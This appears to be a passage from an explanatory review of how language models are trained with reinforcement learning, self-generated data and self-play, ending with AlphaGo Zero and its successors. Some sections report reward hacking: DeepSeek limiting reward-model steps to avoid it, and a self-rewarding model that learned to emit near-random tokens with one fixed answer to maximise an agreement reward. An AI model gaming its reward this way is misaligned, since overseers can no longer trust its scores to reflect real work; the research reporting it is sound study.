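Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this by controlling the pretraining as well. They generated arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve, and pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of them. They then gave the models reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

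On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found with larger models. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, with gains both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were much too hard didn't produce these gains. The same algorithm can therefore appear to bring out existing abilities or create new ones, depending on what the model could already do and which problems it was trained on.

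Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could teach a model to apply a skill in an unfamiliar setting, such as going from problems about a zoo to problems about a school. This failed when the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining. When simple two-operation examples from that setting made up 1%, the model learned to solve much longer problems there, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. One percent of 10 billion pretraining tokens would still be 100 million tokens.

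### Longer training and a few solutions from a teacher

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RLVR could extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and others, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues' own method gives the model added help on the hardest problems.

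The researchers first let a student model try each training problem 256 times. They picked 20 to 43 of the problems it rarely or never solved and asked a stronger teacher model for detailed solutions. They fine-tuned the student on these solutions, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the process three times, choosing new problems each time.

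On three mathematics benchmarks, across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the new method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The new method also solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts.

The teacher's solutions are outside input, so this result isn't evidence that a verifier alone creates abilities. Each student received only 60 to 103 of these solutions in total, but they were for the problems it could learn least from on its own. Where the teacher learned to solve those problems is a separate question.

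The average for ordinary RLVR also obscures large differences between models. Without a teacher, Qwen3-8B gained about 14 points in pass@256 and ended with a higher score than the version trained with a teacher on two of the three benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 15 points. Some starting scores were also surprisingly low. A model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 got only 15.2% on MATH500 on the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 49.8%. The test may have cut off long answers or failed to recognize answers in an unexpected format. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to stay within the length limit or use the expected format.

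### When does an unlikely success count as an ability?

Wang and colleagues explain how small improvements could add up to a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If errors in different steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

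Wang and colleagues treat the first model as unable to solve the problem, because they would expect no successes in 128 attempts. But the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is already about 27%, and in 1,024 attempts it is 92%. The picture changes if the problem has ten steps:

| Attempts | Five steps at 30% | Five steps at 70% | Ten steps at 30% | Ten steps at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
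| 1 | 0.24% | 17% | 0.0006% | 2.8% |
| 128 | 27% | nearly 100% | 0.08% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 92% | nearly 100% | 0.6% | nearly 100% |

Someone who can run 1,024 attempts would say that training made the five-step ability more reliable, while someone who can run only eight would probably call it new. Both would call a ten-step ability new, even though each step improved by the same amount as in the five-step case.

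Extra attempts also help much less without a verifier, because the user may have hundreds of wrong answers and no way to find the right one.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step problems in four algebraic systems, one of them based on a Rubik's Cube. They then tested the models on problems with two to five steps. The product of the models' success rates on the individual steps predicted their success on whole problems well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some individual problems, including single-step ones.

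Practice on single steps helped Wang and colleagues' models, but in Yuan and colleagues' experiment it didn't teach the model to combine functions. Wang and colleagues' models may already have been able to carry a result from one step to the next, in which case they only needed to do each step more accurately. A model that can't connect the steps also needs practice at connecting them.

### From small open models to the frontier

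Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those of the leading companies. Zhang and colleagues' models had 100 million parameters, Cai and colleagues' had 7 or 8 billion, and Yue and colleagues' largest had 32 billion.

Some 2026 evidence suggests that practice at combining skills also helps somewhat larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. It then tested models on chains of three:

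| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained with joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The gains don't shrink steadily with size. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models trained on single problems would have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

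DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide to training at large scale. In its first round of reinforcement learning, the team penalized drift from a reference model with β = 0.001 and replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. In the formula for RLHF, a reward difference of 1 and a β of 0.001 would allow training to multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰. GRPO doesn't follow that formula exactly, but the penalty was clearly too weak to keep the model close to its base. The practical limit was whether the model could find correct answers to reinforce.

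A stronger base model solves more of the difficult problems at least sometimes, so it can learn from problems that a small model can't learn from. Developers can also keep replacing problems as the model improves. So although the zero-signal argument should apply to frontier models too, the point where the small models stopped improving probably isn't a good estimate of the limit for larger ones.

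The lack of a reliable verifier for some tasks also limits this kind of training. DeepSeek had to use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it included these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second round. More steps risked reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted. For tasks without a reliable reward, the team used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

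Frontier AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, but this doesn't settle the dispute either, because a finished proof doesn't show which phase of training made it possible. A developer could learn more by giving the pre-RLVR version of a model thousands of attempts at problems written after its pretraining, and checking whether it ever solves the ones that the post-RLVR version solves easily.

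## Can language models improve on data and grades they produce themselves?

People wrote most of the problems and answer keys in the RLVR experiments. But a language model can also write problems, solutions, grades and ordinary text for another model to train on. If models could keep improving on such material, developers would need much less from people. The obvious objection is that a model trained on its own output learns nothing new and repeats its own mistakes.

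### How copying loses variety

A bell curve shows what can go wrong. Suppose a program takes the heights of 100 people and fits a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) to them by calculating their mean and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It then draws 100 made-up heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so on average each fit makes the variance 1% too small. With n heights per round, the expected variance after t rounds is

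E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀²

where σ₀² is the variance in the real population. With 100 heights per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original. A few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull this average up, and a typical run ends at about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the average, but a typical run still falls to about 36%, because random errors accumulate and no new measurements correct them. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 heights per round, 99% of the expected variance would remain.

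Extreme values disappear first. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, extreme heights that one person in 370 used to have will come up less than once in a million draws. Shumailov and others (2024) described the same pattern in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output, which researchers call model collapse. Lambert summarises the argument as saying that rare facts and styles appear less and less often and small mistakes compound.

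The curve loses much less variance if the program keeps the real measurements, adds each round's made-up heights to them, and fits the curve to the whole pile. Round t then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²) instead of 1 − 1/n. After 100 rounds only 1% of the pile is real, but the expected variance is still about 98% of the original, and it would stay above 98% however long the process ran. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pile, so its errors change the curve less.

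Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry" and says it mostly affects a single model training on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, generating synthetic data with several models, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. Lambert cites work by Gerstgrasser and others, who let real and synthetic data accumulate together, and by Feng and others, who checked synthetic data before training on it.

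A checker prevents collapse by adding information. Suppose a model gets 70% of its sums right, and a calculator is used to discard the rest. The remaining sums are all correct, and each check has added up to 0.88 bits of information that the model didn't have. But checking can't restore variety. If the model has stopped writing sums with negative numbers, checking its output won't bring them back.

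### Where useful synthetic text gets its information

The simplest kind of synthetic text is a reworded document. If one web page mentions that Dante was born in Florence, a model can restate this as a question and answer, a timeline entry and a line in a biography. The fact comes from the web page, and the wordings from what the rewriting model learned about language. Training on varied wordings makes the fact easier for a model to retrieve.

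A model can also write out connections that the original documents leave unstated. One page may describe Dante's exile from Florence and another may date the *Divine Comedy*, without either mentioning that Dante wrote the poem in exile. Yang's Stanford dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), uses this idea to teach a model the contents of a small, specialised collection. The method, EntiGraph, lists the people, places and things in a document and has a language model write about how they relate. A document with 50 of them has 1,225 possible pairs, so a short text can yield a lot of training material. The connections follow from the documents, but the model that writes about them also draws on background knowledge, so some of the information may come from its own training text.

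Yang's next chapter shows that a model can write extra pretraining text without that outside help. The model starts from a fixed amount of human data and doesn't learn from another model already trained to follow instructions, so any improvement has to come from getting more out of the same human text.

In distillation, one model, the student, gets its information from another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "Dante was born in", a human document supplies one continuation, such as "Florence". A teacher might assign 50% to "Florence", 20% to "Italy" and 5% to "1265", so the student also learns which other continuations are reasonable. Many people now use the term more loosely for any training on a stronger model's output.

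A student that only reads the teacher's answers doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose it goes wrong on 0.1% of tokens. If it never recovers, it will spend about five tokens of an average 100-token answer off track. If it recovers immediately, it will spend 0.1. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the answer and the teacher scores each token:

score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

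If the student gave a token a 50% probability and the teacher gives it 5%, the token's score is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. A verifier usually gives only one score for a whole answer.

A model can even be its own teacher, as long as it gets a hint as the teacher that it doesn't get as the student. According to Lambert, the software company Cursor trained its model Composer 2.5 this way. A judge checked the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one. The model then learned to write without the hint what it would have written with it. The hint supplied the new information, which came from the judge and the list.

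### How much synthetic data developers use

Lambert reports that model-written text is now used in every stage of post-training. It has largely replaced human writing as the source of example answers to instructions, because distillation outperforms most human writers at scale. This became possible only with models about as good as GPT-4, since earlier ones, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, weren't reliable enough to write or judge training data. Model-written datasets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca in 2023 to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a later collection of reasoning examples. Developers of recent models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-V2-Flash train several specialist models, for instance in mathematics and programming, and distil them into one.

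Models also help to choose human text. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FineWeb-Edu team had a Llama model rate web pages for educational value, then trained a filter on the ratings. Training on the filtered text raised scores on two knowledge tests by 12% and 24% over unfiltered text. Another project, Craw4LLM, used predicted usefulness to decide which pages to download. It visited 21% of the addresses and got over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection.

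These results show that text and grades from models are useful, but in most cases the model being trained also got outside information from human documents, a stronger teacher or a hint. Some researchers have tried to remove those sources as well by having a model invent its own exercises.

### Exercises with a Python interpreter as judge

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one language model both to propose programming exercises and to solve them. Each round has four steps:

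1. As proposer, the model looks at a few earlier exercises and writes a new program and an input for it, such as a program that removes duplicates from a list and adds up the rest, with the input [2, 2, 5].
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different results each time. Otherwise the result, here 7, becomes the answer key.
3. As solver, the same model tries the exercise several times with one part hidden. It may have to predict the output, find an input that produces 7 (both [2, 5] and [7] would do) or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The interpreter checks each attempt.
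4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 − r, where r is the share of attempts that succeeded, but nothing if all or none did.

For example, the proposer earns 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, and 0.125 if it succeeds in seven. This rewards the proposer for exercises that are hard but possible, which also give the solver a signal to learn from. The researchers supplied one trivial program to start the process, which returns whatever it receives, and they note that the model could have started without it.

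The researchers then tested the models on programming and mathematics problems that people had written, and averaged the two scores:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

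The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher, on average across the two subjects, than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. In mathematics alone it scored 39.1, lower than three models trained on human mathematics problems, which scored between 41.6 and 45.8. Still, its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points even though Zhao and colleagues had given it no mathematics problems.

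Some of that rise may not reflect new skill, because even random rewards can raise a Qwen model's mathematics score. Llama-3.1 gained much less from Absolute Zero than the Qwen models did, and less than the 4.5 points it gained from training on human problems. Pretraining also matters. Of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the one with more training in code began 3.6 points behind in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead.

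The gains grew with model size. The smallest model seemed to stop improving on tasks like those it practised, while the two larger models kept improving beyond 200 training steps. The results don't show how long the larger models could have continued to improve.

### A vote in place of the interpreter

Most questions can't be answered by running a program, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead of a code interpreter. One copy of a base model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions, and a second copy, the solver, answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer becomes the answer key, even if it is wrong.

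The challenger's reward depends on p, the share of the ten answers that match the most common one:

reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

The reward is highest, at 1, when half the answers agree, and falls to 0 when they all do. The challenger loses points for writing many questions with similar wording. After a period of training it writes 8,000 questions, and a filter keeps those on which between three and seven answers agree. The solver then trains on these, earning 1 for each answer that matches the vote. The researchers repeated the cycle three times and averaged the scores on seven mathematics tests:

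| Starting model | Before | Challenger not trained | Challenger trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Training the challenger helped in every case. But for the larger Qwen model, about two-thirds of the gain came from practising on questions from an untrained challenger.

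Huang and colleagues tracked Qwen3 models of three sizes for longer and found that they stopped improving. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, did best after 15 training steps, the next after 30, and the largest, with 4 billion, after 45. The largest then lost 2.5 points in the next 15 steps. All three were still better than when they started.

### Rewarding agreement

A vote among a model's answers works as an answer key only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong ones. In a vote of 32 answers, the right one almost always wins. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, it wins more often than not, and training on the winning answers then makes that mistake more common.

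In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reward separately from question writing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems that people had written, but hid the answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned 1 for each answer that matched the majority.

At first it learned about as fast as a model trained with the real answers. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy on other tests matched that model's. With the third, a harder set called DAPO, it reached 75% of that model's final performance. With each of the three sets, its accuracy on the other tests peaked at about double the starting level.

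Then, after roughly 400 to 600 steps of training on DAPO, accuracy collapsed and the model's reward jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write a string of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This maximized the reward, which depended on whether the model's answers agreed with each other and not on whether they were right. The same thing happened on an easier training set when training went on long enough. Some other methods reward a model for being confident, which doesn't depend on correctness either.

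Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of problems with known answers. Holding back 1% of DAPO was enough, though this means using some human answers again. Another was to train only on the third of the problems that were easiest for the model, which kept accuracy from collapsing through three passes over the data.

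One remedy was to take all the votes before training and keep them fixed. Training was then stable and worked about as well as it did with updated votes at their best. The gain in that experiment came from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answer it already gave most often in 32 attempts. Updating the votes during training added little and could make training unstable.

### When the questions go bad

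R-Zero has another weakness because a model also writes its questions. For example, a question might ask when a train will arrive if it leaves at three o'clock and travels 60 miles, without giving its speed. A solver has to guess the speed, so its answers will vary. The challenger is then rewarded for this disagreement as if the question were good and difficult.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that this happens often. They ran R-Zero for ten rounds with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which initially scored 46.17 on their version of the mathematics tests. Its score rose to 49.10 by the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth. To find out why, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol examine samples of the questions. In the first round, 76.5% were valid, but by the fifth, 39.5% were. R-Zero's filter, which was supposed to remove bad questions, favoured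 them, and only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed it were valid.

The researchers also tested whether the invalid questions made training less effective. Of 1,273 questions, 507 were invalid, and the researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol repair these while changing their difficulty as little as possible. A model trained on the repaired set scored 49.91, against 46.54 for one trained on the original set. Some of the gain may come from GPT-5.6-Sol's skill at writing questions, but the experiment is good evidence that the invalid questions lowered the score.

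The majority votes used as answer keys also became unreliable, and by the tenth round they were right for only 2% of the valid questions. The questions became repetitive too, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording, so it split variants of the most common type into 22 groups.

Li and colleagues then built a version called R-Quest, which first teaches the solver to recognise invalid questions. A copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others from the same batch and rejects it if any of them asks essentially the same thing. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is of the same type as it, and a 6% chance if 30% is.

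R-Quest was still improving in the tenth round, when it scored 51.92. Without the check for invalid questions, the score collapsed late in the run, while without the check for repetition it declined only slightly. But the solver learned to spot invalid questions from GPT-5.6-Sol's annotations, which made up a tenth of its training data in every round. The annotations added only 0.9 points before training on self-generated questions began, so their main effect was to keep the later training from going wrong. A small amount of outside information can therefore make much more self-generated data useful.

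### Practice towards a goal

Even a perfect verifier can't guarantee that exercises are worth doing. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check, accepts only correct proofs, but a model can use it to prove theorems that nobody would want. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network that links related ones. They show that if the network is well connected, a system can make its collection of proved theorems grow exponentially by moving at random from known theorems to new conjectures and proving them. But they note that in practice such systems drift towards artificially complicated theorems, so the growing collection might contain little of interest.

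Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to keep the exercises useful by tying them to 3,323 target problems in Lean, most translated from existing mathematics problems. For each unsolved target, a conjecturer writes a related but easier problem. A solver tries both, and Lean checks the proofs. A third model, the guide, scores the new problem for relevance and clarity. The conjecturer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. The reward is zero for problems that the solver never solves and for the easiest 30%. All three models started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which had already been trained extensively in Lean.

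The researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets solved and estimated where it would level off:

- With the full method, the estimate was 67.1%, about 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.
- Without the guide, it was 65.5%. The conjecturer produced many more solvable problems, but over 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets.
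- With a conjecturer that never learned, the solver soon mastered everything it wrote and ran short of exercises. The result was worse than without the guide, but better than ordinary reinforcement learning.
- With a conjecturer that saw neither the targets nor the guide's scores, the extra exercises didn't help at all.

The full method solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can learn to do more by practicing on exercises it sets itself than it could learn from the available problems.

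Bailey and colleagues also report that after 200 rounds their 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had made eight attempts per target in each round, or about 1,600 per target, and had trained on the same targets. The result shows what repeated attempts and training can achieve on a fixed list of problems, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is better at mathematics in general.

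Other self-training methods have levelled off because they ran out of new training material. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model on a fixed set of questions about satellite images, without any labels. The model's test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the last round added only 0.5 points. Further experiments with a growing set of questions suggested that keeping the set fixed had caused most of the slowdown.

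### Exercises without a checker

An interpreter can't check responses to open-ended requests, such as requests for advice or explanations, and there is no single answer to vote on. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a reward model as the judge. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, writes requests as the challenger and answers them as the solver. It is trained to raise the reward as solver and lower it as challenger, which should make the requests harder over time.

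Training the players only to compete sometimes produced nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code didn't help. The researchers therefore had a frozen copy of the original model score each exchange on seven criteria, such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful, and added this score to both players' rewards.

They then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. Ties don't count as wins, so the original would win only about a third of comparisons with itself. The self-play model won 40.6%, and a model trained on an existing set of requests won 40.9%. Applying self-play to that second model raised its win rate to 43.1%. It improved most on conversational questions and got worse on another set of typical chatbot requests.

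So self-written requests were nearly as good as the existing ones for this small model. But the experiment replaced only the requests. Both kinds of training used the same reward model, which other researchers had built from preference data.

### The gap between judging and producing

All these methods depend on the model judging answers more accurately than it produces them, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets each one right half the time. When it judges its own answers, it prefers the right one on 80 questions and the wrong one on 20. Training on its own judgements can therefore raise its accuracy from 50% to 80%. It then always gives the answer it prefers as a judge, so the gap has closed and more training on its judgements would not help. If the model had started at 90%, the same training would have lowered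 its accuracy.

One way to measure the gap is to compare the accuracy of a model's single answers with that of its majority vote. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero on AIME, the gap was 8.8 points. Shafayat and colleagues' experiments suggest that training closes the gap mostly by raising the accuracy of single answers toward that of the vote. When they trained their model on the test questions without the answers, its majority vote became only slightly more accurate than before training. The model also ended up repeating the same answer across attempts at nearly every question, so another vote would have added almost no information.

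The limit can move if practice also improves the judge. Over ten rounds, R-Quest's solver raised its average accuracy at identifying valid and invalid questions from 64.8% to 72.9%. A version with a fixed judge scored 1.7 points lower in mathematics. Since the solver kept practising on GPT-5.6-Sol's annotations, it isn't clear how much it would have improved without them.

An external verifier avoids this limit because it doesn't share the model's mistakes. A Python interpreter gives the right output for a program even when the model predicts it wrongly. That is probably why Absolute Zero doesn't have R-Zero's problem of false answer keys, although its exercises could still become repetitive or pointless. But an interpreter can check only what follows from the program, so it can't verify where Dante was born. If the model mostly answers "Rome", a majority vote among its answers will confirm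 the mistake.

### What "zero data" leaves in

The full titles of the papers on Absolute Zero and R-Zero include the words "zero data". The phrase means that people supplied no questions or answers for the last phase of training. These and similar systems still received a good deal from outside:

| System | Starting point | Judge | Other outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Pretrained Qwen and Llama models | Python interpreter | One trivial program, three types of exercise |
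| R-Zero | Pretrained Qwen and OctoThinker models | The model's own votes | Instructions to write mathematics questions |
| R-Quest | The same kinds of model | The model's own votes and checks | Annotations from GPT-5.6-Sol |
| Language Self-Play | A Llama model trained to follow instructions | A reward model and the original model | A seven-point scoring guide |
| Self-guided self-play | A model trained to write Lean proofs | Lean and the guide | 3,323 target problems |

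Some of this input is easy to overlook. Bailey and colleagues examined the problems generated in a long trial run, then wrote the guide's instructions so that it would mark down problems with the flaws they had found. They also used 2,048 examples from an OpenAI model to teach the guide the right format. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to answer questions using a search engine. It uses no prepared questions or answers, but the search results still supply facts from outside the model.

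Yang, Xerri and colleagues define self-improvement as a process that runs without continuous human supervision, but they explicitly allow it to use teacher models, verifiers and reward models. By that definition, a model can count as self-improving even when the information it learns from comes from elsewhere.

Pretraining is the largest input in every row of the table. Absolute Zero can start without a sample program only because its model has already learned to write Python from code that people published. A network with random parameters would produce random tokens, which would almost never form a working program, so neither the proposer nor the solver would earn a reward to learn from. Programs such as AlphaZero can learn by self-play from random parameters because the rules of a game give them a short list of legal moves, and even random play ends with a winner.

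## What have machines learned with no human examples?

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind had first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it through self-play. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without imitating people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it started from random parameters and played only against itself for three days. It then won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

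### How search can teach a network

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result, v, which ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of possible moves until it reaches a position the program hasn't examined yet. The network then gives a forecast for that position. This procedure is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

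Q + cP√T / (1 + N)

Q is the average forecast for the positions reached through that move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have included the move, T is the total number of simulations for all moves from the same position, and c sets how much the program explores. The search therefore begins with the moves the network rates most probable and shifts towards those with the highest average forecasts.

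Suppose there are only two moves, the network gives A 80% and B 20%, and c is 1. The positions after A average 0.1, but those after B average 0.4, because B leads to a capture several moves later. If the averages stay there, the 1,600 simulations will try A about 100 times and B about 1,500 times. The shares of the visits, roughly 6% and 94%, are the search's own probabilities, π. They become the target for training the network:

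loss = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p + a small penalty on large parameters

Here z is the final result of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and p is the network's probability for each move. The middle term is the cross-entropy that language models are also trained to minimise, but the target is the search's move probabilities instead of the next word a person wrote. In the example it is about 1.5, and it would fall to about 0.2 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

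The whole training process repeats four steps:

1. The program plays 25,000 games against itself, running a search before each move. It adds some random noise to the network's probabilities so that every move has a chance of being tried.
2. The rules of Go determine who won each game. The program stores every position with its search probabilities and the result.
3. The training program adjusts the network using positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games.
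4. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

A network trained to copy experts has no examples of moves better than theirs. Search can find better moves because it evaluates a move by the positions that follow, and positions near the end of a game are easier to evaluate. When a simulation reaches the end, the rules determine the result exactly. At first, only these finished games provide reliable information. As the network learns from them, its forecasts improve for positions a few moves from the end, and then for earlier ones.

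Language models that learn from the majority vote among their own answers soon produce single answers as good as the vote. In AlphaGo Zero, a better network also makes the search better, so the search can remain stronger than the network alone. After a longer training run of 40 days, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means about a 75% chance of winning. The network alone may never match the search, because some positions need step-by-step calculation.

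### Did human games help or hurt?

Silver and colleagues rated the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero against its predecessors:

| Program | Elo rating | Trained on human games? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | No |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 | Yes |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 3,144 | Yes |

The three-day run used 4.9 million games of self-play, and the program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. The 40-day run used a larger network and 29 million games.

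The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in games that people had played online. This network played better at first, and it always predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The experiment compared self-play with pure imitation, but did not test imitation followed by self-play.

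AlphaGo Master is a closer test of that option. It had the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used hand-designed input features and an older method of evaluating positions by playing them out quickly, and any of these three differences could have held it back. The match is therefore strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games, but weaker evidence that human games do harm.

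AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. Later it found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and eventually it preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

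### From Go to chess, shogi and Atari

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero, a more general version, to three games. They trained a separate network for each game but used almost the same settings.

| Game | Time to overtake an earlier program | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|
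| Chess | Stockfish, 4 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo, under 2 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | AlphaGo Lee, 8 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Chess was in some ways a harder test of learning without human knowledge than Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that nobody had found good rules of thumb for evaluating Go positions, so even the earlier programs had to learn how to evaluate them. In chess, programmers had spent decades refining such rules. Stockfish scored positions using hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety, and examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second, using its network to choose them more selectively.

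AlphaZero's short training times required a lot of hardware. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Four hours on 5,000 processors is equivalent to about 2.3 years on one. In the matches, AlphaZero ran on four specialised processors and Stockfish ran on ordinary ones, so the hardware wasn't equal there either.

AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game to look ahead, while its successor, MuZero, learns a substitute for them. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), one part of MuZero's network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state, along with a predicted reward. A third part predicts the result and proposes moves. The tree search runs entirely on hidden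 states, which don't have to look like a board because training adjusts them only to make predictions of moves, rewards and results accurate.

MuZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on a collection of Atari video games, where AlphaZero's method had no rules to consult. It plans with a learned model of each game instead of the rules, but it had to play the real games in a simulator to learn that model. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed.

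### What the programs still got from people

The AlphaGo Zero team listed the knowledge of Go they had built into the program. They gave it the legal moves in each position, the effect of each move and a way to score a finished game. The network took in the board as a 19-by-19 image. They also used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, which gave them eight training positions for every one played. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry.

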